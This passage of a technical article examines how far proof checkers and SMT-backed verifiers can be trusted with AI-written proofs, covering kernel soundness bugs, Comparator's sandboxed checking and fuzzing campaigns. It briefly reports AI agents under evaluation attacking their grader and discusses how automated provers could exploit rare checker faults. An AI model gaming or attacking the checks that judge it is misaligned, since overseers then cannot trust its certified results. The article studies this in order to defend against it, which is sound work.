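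For the summing program, Isabelle would produce a protected value stating the equation, normally with no record of the steps. Checking the result again means rerunning the proof script through the same kernel. Paulson accepts that a sceptic has to trust that kernel, because there is no certificate to check with another tool. He adds that neither design addresses the script that people read. He wants scripts to be legible too, partly because a readable proof can expose a wrong definition.

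The Lean and Rocq design lets a reviewer move a finished AI-written proof to a clean machine and check it with software that the AI system never touched. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, listed 36 checkers in late November 2026, counting variants, in languages that include Rust, Haskell and COBOL. Lean's official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test suite and accepted all 150 valid ones. Nine of the other checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, so the choice of second checker matters. Rechecking also takes little processor time. The official kernel needs about 34 minutes for Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library of over two million lines, and the fastest checker needs about one minute.

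### What the kernels contain

Dvořák (2025), in *Trusted codebase size*, asked other Lean users how many lines of code they had to trust. Floris van Doorn tentatively put Lean's own kernel at about 20,000 lines, and put the independent checkers at 6,000 to 8,000, including code that only displays results. Z3 is about 26 times the size of even the 20,000-line estimate. Van Doorn added that, as far as he knew, Lean's kernel had not been designed to be as small as possible.

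Much of that code goes beyond bare logic. A kernel for Lean or Rocq is also an interpreter, because the type checker has to calculate to confirm that `sum 3` and 6 are the same number. In the logic, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another number, so a million is zero with the successor function applied a million times. Lean's kernel stores it as an ordinary binary number instead. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that the kernel also has 15 built-in operations on such numbers, including multiplication and remainder. Users therefore have to trust that the fast operations agree with the logical definitions.

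Inductive types, such as lists and trees, need more kernel code. When a user declares one, Lean's kernel checks the declaration and generates an induction principle for it, as it did with `Nat.rec`. If that principle were too strong, users could prove falsehoods. Lean 3 translated the harder cases, such as types defined in terms of each other, into simple ones before passing them to the kernel. Lean 4 moved that work into the kernel for speed, and Carneiro reports that some soundness bugs appeared when features of this kind were added to the kernel.

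Rocq's kernel accepts recursive functions directly, so it needs a guard checker to confirm that the recursion ends. Without this check, a user could define f(n) = f(n) + 1 and derive 0 = 1. Carneiro names the guard checker as a past source of soundness bugs. Isabelle keeps most of this machinery outside its kernel, in packages that construct inductive types and recursive functions from simpler definitions. The kernel checks each step of the construction.

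Carneiro is also trying to verify a kernel. His Lean4Lean is a complete checker written in Lean. It took 59 minutes to check Mathlib and the libraries Mathlib depends on, while the official kernel took 45 minutes on the same machine. He has proved the main body of its type checker correct, but not its treatment of inductive types or the code that adds new definitions. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no proof inside Lean can establish unconditionally that Lean's logic is sound, so users have to accept its soundness on other grounds. Carneiro proved in an earlier paper that Lean 3's logic is consistent if standard set theory, extended with axioms about very large sets, is consistent.

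### From the theorem to the running program

Paulson's most important remaining concern is whether the definitions and theorem statements are right, which he considers more serious for real systems than for mathematics. The kernel can't help with this, but it reduces how much a person has to read. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) verifies nine programs for Nvidia graphics processors, totalling 454 instructions. Its description of the processor's instruction language takes 2,629 lines of Lean, and the proofs take 34,034. A reviewer has to study the description and the theorem statements, but not the proofs, which the kernel checks. A second theorem for each program shows that at least one concrete run satisfies the main theorem's assumptions, which rules out a proof that holds only because its assumptions contradict each other.

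Aeneas, a tool by Son Ho, Jonathan Protzenko and Aymeric Fromherz, replaces a hand-written language description with a translator. It converts Rust programs into Lean functions that don't modify memory, according to Lean's page on the tool. For example, a Rust function might receive a writable reference to a 32-bit total and add i to it. The Lean version takes the old total and i, and returns the new total, or an error if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. Microsoft uses Aeneas to verify a Rust version of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure.

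The kernel doesn't check that the Lean function behaves like the Rust one. If Aeneas overlooked overflow, Lean could accept a theorem about the summing loop that the Rust program violates at n = 92,682. Aeneas users trust the translation, much as Dafny users trust the step from Dafny to Boogie, but they don't have to trust the later steps, because each one produces a proof that the kernel checks.

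A program written in Lean needs no translation into the prover, but users must trust Lean's compiler to translate it correctly into C. The compiler also replaces some definitions with faster hand-written code that the proofs don't cover. Some projects avoid the compiler. According to a June 2026 talk by the Lean team, SampCert, a verified library Amazon has deployed for adding random noise to private data, uses its own small code extractor, which users must trust instead. The *2025 extraction report* (2025) describes another route, through Rocq's code extraction, which produces programs that run about 2.5 times slower than those from Lean's compiler. For C programs, CompCert largely removes the need to trust the compiler, because its developers proved in Rocq that its translation preserves the program's meaning.

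Proofs can also leave out part of the program. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the first seL4 proof, finished in 2009, covered 7,500 lines of C but not the other 1,200 lines of C, which start the system up, or the 600 lines of assembly.

The table lists what users must trust in three cases, apart from the hardware and operating system.

| Part | Program written in Lean | Rust program, through Aeneas | seL4 in Isabelle, 2009 |
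|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | the theorem and every definition it uses | the same | the same |
| Logic | Lean's type theory and three standard axioms | the same | higher-order logic and its axioms |
| Checker | Lean's kernel or an independent one | the same | Isabelle's kernel |
| Meaning of the program | Lean's own definitions | Aeneas's translation | a formal model of C |
| Compiler | Lean to C, then a C compiler | Rust compiler | C compiler |
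| Code outside the proof | Lean's runtime and hand-written replacements | Rust's runtime and code marked `unsafe` | assembly and start-up code |

### Axiom reports and compiled evaluation

Lean's editor shows a blue double check mark beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if that proof relies on a lemma whose own proof is missing. Lean's reference manual recommends checking for such gaps with the command `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name, which lists every axiom that the theorem and the lemmas behind it depend on. The list normally contains at most three standard axioms. One makes statements that imply each other equal, another is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third concerns treating related objects as equal. A missing proof appears as `sorryAx`, and any axiom that the proof's author added appears under its own name.

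Some projects run this check automatically. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) describes a gate that fails if any theorem uses an axiom beyond the standard three. It also forbids `native_decide`, a tactic that proves statements by running compiled code.

Suppose a theorem says that a checking function returns "true" on a large table of data. The kernel can establish this by evaluating the function step by step. `native_decide` instead compiles the function to machine code, runs it, and adds an axiom stating that the answer was "true". This is much faster, but the theorem then depends on the compiler, the runtime and every hand-written replacement in the libraries. If the compiled code and the logical definition disagree, as in the string example from Trail of Bits, a user can prove something false. Independent checkers can't repeat the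 evaluation because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

Program proofs often have this problem because `bv_decide`, Lean's tactic for fixed-size machine integers, uses compiled evaluation. Lean's manual describes such built-in uses as generally trustworthy, since the extra code is fixed and its developers have vetted it. Even projects that set out to remove solvers can still depend on the compiler. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026), on hardware for post-quantum cryptography, replaced 363 queries to both Z3 and cvc5 about one small case with general theorems in Lean. Its core theorems require trust only in the kernel, but one result about the encryption standard ML-KEM also requires trust in the compiler.

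*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) gives two Lean proofs, both written with AI tools, that multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2 takes at least 23 multiplications. The proof has to rule out an enormous number of cases. In the first version, compiled code did the largest checks, and the axiom report lists 4,381,047 axioms beyond the three standard ones, one for each evaluation. In the second, the kernel evaluated everything, and the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

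Compiled checking was 100 to 1,000 times faster per case. The second version avoided the compiler but still took only about 530,000 processor-hours, compared with 478,000 for the first, because Tomar found a mathematical way to make the largest search ten times smaller.

Lean finds a compiled checker by name and doesn't confirm that it was compiled from the definition in the theorem. Tomar got Lean to accept a proof of "False" by using a toy checker whose compiled version was out of date. This can happen without an attack, because files left over from an earlier build are enough.

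### A separate judge for untrusted proofs

Lean's `#print axioms` command reports which axioms a proof uses, but a Lean file can contain programs that change how Lean behaves. Rute (2025) therefore argued that a tool for judging proofs shouldn't rely on this command, which he classed as user-interface code that may have bugs. An untrustworthy author could also redefine something deep in a library, or use look-alike characters to make a changed definition appear familiar.

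Lean's *Comparator* checks proofs in this situation. The person who wants the proof writes a challenge file that defines `sum` and states the theorem `sum_eq`, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The AI system supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which limits how their code can affect the rest of the machine, and exports the results in a plain format. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that every definition the theorem depends on is identical in both files and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It then checks the proof with Lean's kernel, and optionally with nanoda as well. The comparison would fail if the solution had redefined `sum` to make the theorem trivial.

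With both kernels switched on, Comparator accepts a false theorem only if both kernels are wrong, or if the sandbox or Comparator itself fails. This assumes that the user wrote the right challenge and did not compile the solution beforehand, since compiling it could have altered the challenge file.

Comparator offers less protection when the AI system writes the program as well as the proof. The challenge then leaves a definition open, and Comparator can check the definition's type but not whether it is the one the user had in mind. The tool's documentation gives the example of a challenge to supply a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solution can instead supply the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof immediate. According to the documentation, someone or something else must always review solutions of this kind.

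### What fuzzing found in lean-zip

The lean-zip experiment at kirancodes.me tested the parts of this list that a kernel can't check. Its author, Kiran, first removed all theorems and documentation from the compression library, so that signs of verification wouldn't cause the testing agent, a version of Claude, to stop early. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of malformed inputs, and wrote 48 attack files based on known weaknesses in zlib. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code. Four inputs caused crashes, and the agent traced them to the archive reader and Lean's runtime.

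A ZIP archive records the size of each compressed file, and the archive reader tried to reserve that much memory without checking that number against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive with a recorded file size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop. Nobody had specified how the reader should handle such an archive.

The runtime fault was in the C++ function that reserves memory for arrays of bytes. For n bytes of data it requests 24 + n bytes. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data into them. Every version of Lean 4 up to that date had the fault, and any program that read a file with an unchecked length could trigger it.

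The clean result for the application code is weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks, because Lean's type system and array checks already prevent most memory errors, even in unproved code. The archive reader, for example, had no theorems, and its own Lean code had no memory errors either. The agent's tools detect crashes, memory errors and undefined behaviour, so they wouldn't detect a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes. The main theorem rules out that error, and is better evidence of its absence than any number of test runs.

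One of the two faults was in code without a specification, and the other was in code that every compiled Lean program relies on, so neither contradicts a theorem that the kernel accepted. Kiran compares the result with an earlier study by Yang and colleagues, in which random testing of CompCert found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

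## How often have the checkers accepted something false?

Solvers, verifiers and proof-assistant kernels have all accepted false claims. People found nearly all the known cases by deliberately looking for them, mostly through random testing around 2020 and increasingly with language models in 2026.

### Wrong answers from SMT solvers

Anyone who tests a solver on random formulas, a method known as fuzzing, has to know the right answers. A random formula may or may not be satisfiable, so the tester can't tell whether the solver got it right. Donaldson (2026), who spent twelve years on verification before moving to fuzzing, describes a solution called semantic fusion. The tester starts with two formulas that are known to be satisfiable:

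x > 0 ∧ x > 1  and  y < 0 ∧ y < 1.

The tester then introduces a new variable z, which stands for x + y, and replaces one x by z − y and one y by z − x:

x > 0 ∧ z − y > 1 ∧ z − x < 0 ∧ y < 1.

The new formula must be satisfiable, because any solution of the original pair still works once z is set to x + y. For example, with x = 2 and y = −1, z is 1 and all four comparisons hold. A solver that returns "unsat" therefore has a soundness bug of the kind that could make Dafny accept a false verification condition.

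Comparing two solvers is another way to find errors without knowing the correct answer in advance. OpFuzz, presented in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020), swaps an operator in an existing formula for another that fits the same types, such as < for ≥, and checks whether the solvers' answers disagree. Its developers ran it on Z3 and on CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, from September 2019 to September 2020. The solvers' developers confirmed 819 distinct bugs, of which 184 were soundness bugs, 157 in Z3 and 27 in CVC4.

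The fuzzer STORM found 29 critical bugs in three mature solvers by altering existing formulas, according to *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020). None of the original formulas exposed these bugs, so a solver can pass its usual tests and still be wrong on similar formulas. Researchers have since collected about 3,700 formulas that triggered various kinds of bugs from the issue trackers of Z3, cvc5 and other solvers, as *Once4All* (2025) reports.

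The totals overstate the danger to users of a verifier. *Once4All*, like earlier fuzzing studies, counts a soundness bug whenever one solver returns "sat" and another "unsat", regardless of which is wrong. A wrong "sat" only makes Dafny reject a correct program. Many of the OpFuzz bugs appeared only with non-default settings (330 of the 819) or in areas such as strings and floating-point numbers that most verification conditions never use. But OpFuzz also found bugs in integer arithmetic and arrays, which verifiers use constantly.

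Solvers still give wrong answers. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build verified checkers for solvers' results and found five solvers, including Z3, that wrongly reported "unsat". The paper also reports soundness defects in three programs that check solvers' proofs, including drat-trim, a standard checker for SAT solvers.

### Dafny and other verifiers

A fuzzer for a whole verifier has to test the translation into formulas as well as the solver. *Testing Dafny* introduced such a fuzzer, called XDsmith. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman, 2026) explains that XDsmith generates annotated Dafny programs whose correct verification results are known in advance. It has found a soundness bug if Dafny accepts a program containing an assertion that must fail. It can also reveal that Dafny rejects a program whose assertions all hold, but that weakness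 can't cause Dafny to certify anything false.

XDsmith exposed 31 confirmed bugs across Dafny's verifier and its four compilers. The programs it generated had no loops and never modified memory, so they didn't test how Dafny's translation cuts loops at their invariants.

Two other fuzzers, fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz, look for compiler errors by translating one Dafny program into several languages and comparing how the translations behave. Donaldson, who has worked on this kind of testing, calls such errors "particularly insidious" because the source is correct and the proof valid, so neither code review nor the verifier will reveal them.

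Nauta and colleagues looked for crashes rather than false acceptances. They found several in VerCors, a verifier for concurrent programs, including one triggered by C++ names containing only the letters u and l. They found none in Dafny, perhaps because earlier fuzzing had already led to fixes for the easy ones.

Other verification tools have had faults too. Researchers found fifty bugs in Frama-C, an analysis platform for C, by testing it with random C programs generated by Csmith. Frama-C's developers fixed them. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) reports that differential testing exposed soundness or precision problems in four of six mature program analysers.

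Donaldson and colleagues also tested commercial tools that check whether a hardware design matches its high-level model. Their fuzzer, Equifuzz, generated complicated designs built to be equivalent to trivial ones. When a tool failed to prove the equivalence, its report often included the wrong value it had computed for the design. The researchers could then ask the tool to prove that the design produced that value, and the tool often did. The fault behind the failed proof could therefore also make the tool certify something false, whereas a failure to prove something true is normally only a nuisance.

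None of these campaigns tested Verus or F*. Both normally rely on Z3, so bugs in Z3 can affect them too. There is no comparable count of bugs in their own translators, but that doesn't show that the translators have fewer bugs.

### Proofs of False in the kernels

People usually demonstrate a soundness bug in a kernel by getting it to accept a proof of the proposition "False", from which every other statement follows. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a paper about a large mathematical collaboration that used Lean, describes such bugs as "rare but not entirely non-existent". A user who assumes contradictory axioms can also prove False, but that is not a kernel bug.

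People have found some of these bugs through careful work, as when Carneiro's effort to verify Lean's kernel led to the discovery and repair of one. In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to search for them. It found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in the independent Lean checker nanoda, one in Carneiro's Lean4Lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Stérin gave the model more expert hints for Rocq, so these numbers aren't a fair comparison of Rocq and Lean.

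In July the Lean team fixed two soundness bugs in the official kernel. Patrick Hulin found the first with GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel didn't check that the value of an "opaque" declaration (one whose definition the kernel won't unfold) contained no free variables, which are placeholders with no meaning outside the expression that introduced them. It already made this check for ordinary definitions and theorems. Exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and Lean's developers point out that such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Proofs checked with Comparator were safe.

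The second bug was more serious because Comparator could also accept a proof that exploited it. A supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture revealed the bug. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has settled it in nearly a century. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false, produced with AI assistance and with no step left unproved. Both the official kernel and a slightly outdated version of nanoda accepted the proof.

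De Moura later published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug concerned nested inductive types, which contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of trees. The kernel handles such a type by generating an auxiliary one. If the surrounding type had a "phantom" parameter, one not used in any of its fields, the argument in that position disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. Lean's normal front end does check these arguments, so only a program that sent its declaration directly to the kernel could exploit the bug.

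The current nanoda had no such gap. The older version that accepted the proof had an unrelated one, which was that it didn't verify the type name in a projection, an expression that picks one field out of a record. The Collatz proof got past both checkers because the part that Lean's kernel didn't check contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that models had become strong enough to find bugs like this one.

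Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July, and the Lean team had a fix ready an hour later. They then went through the rest of the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes, of which the developers class five as fixes for soundness problems and a sixth as a possible one. The five, including the two from July, are:

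| What the developers fixed | Could a false proof get past Comparator with only the official kernel? |
|---|---|
| Free variables in the values of opaque declarations | no |
| Unchecked arguments to phantom parameters | yes |
| A soundness issue in the module system | no |
| Failure to recognise some types that may turn out to be propositions | yes |
| User-chosen names that clash with the kernel's internal names for nested types | no |

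This review missed at least one fault. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* contains a proof of False that the official kernel accepted in versions 4.28.0 to 4.33.0. The kernel generated a faulty induction principle for a specially constructed type. Checkers that build the principle in their own way rejected the proof.

Version 4.34.0 then fixed three soundness issues that OpenAI had reported after adversarial testing with AI, according to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026). An OpenAI agent turned one of them into two different proofs of False. (The Arena's case may be one of the three.)

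Trail of Bits also used a language model, GPT-5.6, to find a mismatch between Lean's logical and compiled string functions, which it published in September 2026. The company emphasises that this was not a kernel fault. Its joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on `native_decide`, so Lean's axiom report listed an extra axiom, which anyone who followed the recommended procedure would have noticed. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the bug report and removed the rest of the mismatch five days later.

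### Why the counts do not rank the tools

These records list 157 soundness bugs in Z3 over one year and about eight in Lean between July and the release of version 4.34.0, but the difference does not mean that Lean is twenty times safer.

Bug counts depend on how hard people have looked. Donaldson notes that the number of bugs a fuzzing campaign finds depends as much on how reliable the target is, and how thoroughly earlier campaigns have cleaned it up, as on the quality of the fuzzer. Z3 underwent a year of automated testing that could try enormous numbers of formulas. Lean's kernel had its first intense scrutiny in the summer of 2026, and most of its known faults were found within weeks. Stérin's search of the kernel in March had found nothing, although the fault behind the Arena's proof of False was probably already present, since version 4.28.0 had it.

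The bugs also differ in who is likely to hit them. Both of the July bugs in Lean required a program that bypassed the normal front end, which someone proving theorems in the ordinary way would never do. A Dafny user could hit a Z3 bug without trying to, because the verifier generates the formulas from the program and the user rarely sees them. How often this happens is unknown. Fuzzers are designed to produce formulas that expose faults, so their success rate doesn't show how often everyday verification runs into one.

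The damage from a kernel bug is also easier to repair. Once the Lean team fixes one, users can quickly run their stored proofs through the new kernel and investigate any that it rejects. Dafny users can re-verify their programs with a repaired Z3 too, but proof instability will make some fail for reasons unrelated to the repair. A failure could mean that the old result was false, or only that the new solver searched in a different order.

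I still expect a proof accepted by a kernel to be wrong less often than a verdict from an SMT-backed verifier, because the kernel is smaller and the proof can be checked again. The bug counts add little to these reasons.

### Rare faults and persistent authors

An automated system can make millions of attempts at a proof and keep the first one that passes, so even a very rare fault in the checker matters. As an invented example, suppose one attempt in a million triggers a fault that makes the checker accept a false claim. The chance of at least one false acceptance in n independent attempts is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. The last column of the table adds a second checker with an equally rare, unrelated fault.

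| Attempts | One checker | Two checkers, unrelated faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in a million |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 1 in 100,000 |

An automated search also makes most of its attempts on false claims, where they do the most harm. When a claim is true and easy to prove, the search soon finds a valid proof and stops. A false claim has no valid proof, so the search continues until it reaches its limit on attempts or hits a fault in the checker. For example, if 990 of 1,000 functions are correct and need at most a hundred attempts each, and the limit is ten million attempts per function, the single checker would almost certainly certify all ten incorrect functions.

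Real attempts are not independent, because samples from one model resemble each other. This makes an unusual fault harder to hit by chance. But a system that learns from what passes, or that can read the checker's source code, may do far better than chance. The Collatz proof depended on two faults in two different programs, a combination that blind sampling would almost never hit.

There is also evidence that AI agents attack the software that judges them. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* discusses the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which agents under evaluation attacked the grader first. The grader decided whether the agents had succeeded, as a proof kernel would, but it was not a proof kernel.

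Donaldson is less worried. He accepts that there is a strong case for treating verification tools as critical software, but adds in a footnote that he is "not fully sold" on how dangerous their bugs are. There is some support for his view, since people had to search hard for most of these faults, and Fonseca and colleagues found most of their 16 bugs in unverified code around the proofs. He may well be right about programs and proofs that people write in good faith.

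His doubt is harder to maintain for machine-written proofs. Donaldson himself argues that in many settings nobody needs to trust a language model's output, because a conventional proof checker can verify it independently. That argument relies entirely on the checker, while the number of attempted proofs is growing and some of the systems writing them can find kernel bugs.

### More kernels, or less in each kernel

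De Moura proposes using several independent kernels. He argues that the Collatz episode supports this, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two implementations, but he warns that users must keep both programs up to date. Lean's developers have said they will invest in more testing, hardening and independent checkers.

The invented figures for two checkers show how much this could help, but they depend on the faults being unrelated and on attempts hitting them by chance. Checkers that share code may also share bugs. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that Lean4Lean derives directly from the official C++ kernel and is "not really an independent implementation". Lean4Lean did have the phantom-parameter bug, because Carneiro had ported that part of the code.

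Two checkers with unrelated bugs protect less against a deliberate attack than against an accidental error. One proof can exploit both bugs, as Kumar's did, so an attacker can look for a bug in each checker separately and then combine them. The difficulty is then closer to that of two separate searches than to that of hitting both bugs by chance. A second kernel still forces the attacker to find another bug and make both work in the same proof.

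In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, Paulson objects that Lean's kernel does too much, using the Collatz episode as his example. He says he isn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and somebody may discover a terrible one tomorrow.

The Lean fixes fit his complaint well. At least four of the twelve kernel changes in version 4.33.0 concern inductive types, as does the faulty induction principle in the Arena's test. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026) describes another tightened check on how a new datatype may refer to itself. Isabelle builds inductive types outside its kernel, so a mistake in that code should make the construction fail rather than produce a false theorem.

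Shrinking the kernel and writing more kernels are compatible remedies, because simpler rules would make it easier to write new checkers without copying the official one.

The Lean Kernel Arena turns known faults in proof checkers into permanent tests for the existing checkers. It ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, and considers speed only after correctness. Its suite also has 30 corner cases with no agreed right answer, and the checkers disagree on some of them. The maintainers know of no way to exploit these differences. The official kernel rejects all the invalid proofs in the suite, but these are only the ones people have already collected, and finding others will take further searches.

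## Can an SMT-backed verifier produce proofs that a small kernel checks?

A better kernel helps users of Dafny, Verus or F* only if it has a proof to check. Researchers have tried four ways to provide such proofs: proving a verification method sound once and for all, generating a certificate for each run of a verifier, having solvers output proofs, and building whole verifiers inside proof assistants. Each approach removes different parts from the trusted computing base, but none yet takes everyday Dafny, Verus or F* code from source text to a kernel-checked theorem.

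### Proving the method sound once

Verus relies on an argument that programmers can use its special pointer types without breaking Rust's guarantees. The first paper on Verus formalised only a small, idealised part of that argument, without concurrency. In VerusBelt, Hance and colleagues prove much more of it in Rocq. They define what each type means in a logic for reasoning about memory, then prove that allocating, freeing, reading and writing through these types follow the rules that Verus assumes. Their main theorem is that a program can't cause undefined behaviour, such as reading freed memory, if it passes the type rules and the resulting condition is true.

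This kind of proof can expose a mistake in a feature's design before anyone builds the feature. Verus supports writable references only in certain contexts, but its developers want full support. One established model treats a writable reference as a pair of values: its current value and the value it will have when the borrow ends. If verification-only code could read the future value, add one, and store the result through the same reference, the future value would have to equal itself plus one, and Verus could prove anything from that contradiction. Hance and colleagues prevent this by forbidding verification-only values from depending on future values, and they prove the restricted rules sound.

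VerusBelt removes the need to assume that the rules for these types are sound, at least for the subset it models. It doesn't verify any of the Verus software, so users still have to trust Verus's translator, solvers and library axioms, as well as the code that deletes proof annotations before compilation. If that code deleted an infinite loop by mistake, the compiled program would behave differently from the verified one, and VerusBelt wouldn't detect the error. VerusBelt's model also simplifies Rust, for example in how it lays out data in memory.

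Nezamabadi and colleagues replaced the software too, for a smaller language, a subset of Dafny with integers, strings, arrays, `while` loops and recursive methods. They worked in HOL4, a proof assistant in the same family as Isabelle. An interpreter written in HOL4's logic defines what each program does. Their verification condition generator comes with a proof that, if the conditions it generates are true, every method terminates and meets its specification according to that interpreter. Their compiler translates Dafny into CakeML, a programming language that already has a verified compiler to machine code.

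The main example is McCarthy's 91 function. For n above 100 it returns n − 10, and otherwise it calls itself on n + 11 and then again on the result, which gives 91 for every n up to 100. The final theorem states what the compiled CakeML function returns for every integer. The theorem doesn't refer to any of Dafny's own software, so a parsing error in Dafny's front end could have prevented the proof but couldn't have made the theorem false.

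This route has no connection to an SMT solver yet. Nezamabadi and colleagues proved the conditions by hand for the 91 function and for a method that swaps two array elements, and they say the manual approach doesn't scale well. They also ran their VCG on a summing method much like the one used here, but didn't try to prove the resulting conditions.

As printed, one of those conditions looks false. The loop runs while i ≤ n, and the condition requires n − i to be at least zero after every pass. For n = 3, the last pass leaves i at 4, so n − i is −1. Ordinary Dafny accepts this loop because it only requires the measure to be non-negative when a pass begins. The mismatch wouldn't make the verified VCG unsound, since soundness only rules out accepting wrong programs, not rejecting correct ones.

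### A certificate for each run

Verifying an existing tool is much harder than verifying a new one for a small language. In *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator*, Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers (2021) consider it infeasible to verify Boogie itself, which has over 30,000 lines of C# and a history of more than 5,000 changes. They instead modified Boogie to produce an Isabelle proof each time it verifies a program. The proof shows that the program is correct if the formula sent to the solver is true. Isabelle's kernel checks the proof without examining Boogie's code.

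The certificate follows Boogie through three main steps. First, Boogie cuts each loop at its invariant. It then replaces assignments with statements about fresh variables, so the body of the summing loop becomes:

```
assume i1 == i0 + 1;
assume s1 == s0 + i1;
```

Finally, it computes the formula and encodes Boogie's types in it. For each step, the certificate proves that if the output is correct, the input is correct too. If a bug made Boogie drop the preservation assertion from the summing loop, the proof for the first step would fail.

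Parthasarathy and colleagues collected 100 programs from Boogie's test suite that used only the features they supported, and generated certificates for 96. For ten textbook algorithms, the certificates were 41 to 89 times as long as the programs. A 22-line program that sums an array needed 1,534 lines of Isabelle. Isabelle took between 19 and 53 seconds to check each of the ten certificates, which is slow compared with ordinary verification, but a developer would only need a certificate for a version about to be released.

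The certificates assume that the solver was right. They also leave out Boogie's earliest steps, such as replacing a method call with the method's specification. The biggest gap for Dafny users was that the 2021 work didn't support maps, which Dafny's translation uses to represent memory.

These certificates don't cover Dafny's translation into Boogie, which is another 17,200 lines of C#. The nearest equivalent with certificates is the translation into Boogie from Viper, an intermediate language for verifiers of Go, Java, Python and Rust. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (Parthasarathy, Dardinier et al., 2024) presents a method that generates an Isabelle proof that every failing run of the Viper program has a matching failing run of the Boogie program, so if the Boogie program can't fail, neither can the Viper program.

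A single line of the translation is often sound only because of a check elsewhere. For example, Viper's translator checks once that a method's specification makes sense and skips that check at each call. The certificate must track such dependencies. The researchers also found a way to model the kind of map that Viper and Dafny use to represent memory.

Isabelle accepted the certificates for all 72 Viper files tested, which contain 299 methods. The average check took 39 seconds and the longest about four minutes. These files don't represent Viper code in general, because the supported subset excludes loops and the researchers edited some files by hand to fit it. The researchers designed the method to carry over to Dafny's translation, but haven't applied it there.

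Strub and colleagues produced a similar certificate for part of an earlier version of F*, in which the type checker had checked itself. According to Parthasarathy and colleagues, that certificate also assumed that the solver's formulas were true.

A certificate can also cover the solver's answers if it records enough of the run. *Foundational VeriFast* (Jacobs, 2026) does this for VeriFast, a C and Rust verifier written in about 30,000 lines of OCaml. VeriFast executes each function with symbols in place of numbers and keeps a list of the memory the function owns. When the function reads or writes through a pointer, VeriFast uses an SMT solver to check whether an entry on the list has the same address.

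Jacobs's version saves the outcomes as hints, such as "use entry 1" or "this branch is impossible", and puts them in a Rocq script. Rocq then replays the run using a simpler algorithm, which Jacobs has proved sound relative to a formal model of Rust. Rocq must itself prove that entry 1 matches, so a wrong answer from the solver would make the replay fail. Users don't have to trust VeriFast or its solver, but they must trust that the script contains the same program and specification as the source file.

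Jacobs calls this an early result and demonstrates it on one program, which reverses a linked list. The replay doesn't support loops or structs yet. Its last step uses simple tactics for equalities and true-or-false logic, which couldn't do the algebra in the summing program. The model of Rust is also known to be unsound, because it treats every local variable's memory as valid until the function ends. A function that uses a variable's memory after the variable has gone out of scope could pass.

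### Making the solver write a proof

Checking a solver's reasoning is usually much easier than finding it. In the earlier example, Z3 rejects the combination x < 0, y < 0 and x + y > 0. The solver may have tried many cases before reaching this combination, but the refutation takes one line. Adding the first two inequalities gives x + y < 0, which contradicts the third. Facts about "all j" are just as easy to check afterwards. Triggers matter only while the solver is searching for useful instances, and once it has recorded that it used j = k, a kernel can confirm that instance in one step.

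A proof assistant can use such a record in two ways. In proof reconstruction, a tactic turns each recorded step into inferences that the kernel checks. Isabelle can do this for proofs from Z3 and veriT, another solver, and the Lean-SMT library does it in Lean for proofs from cvc5. The other way is to write a checker for the solver's records, prove the checker correct once, and then run it on each record. SMTCoq does this in Rocq. Lean's `bv_decide` also runs a verified checker on an outside solver's output, but it relies on compiled evaluation to do so.

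Replay can fail even when the solver's answer is correct. Solvers simplify formulas before they search, and a record may contain a step that treats two formulas as equivalent without explaining why. The proof assistant then has to find the missing argument itself. Z3's proofs include such unexplained steps.

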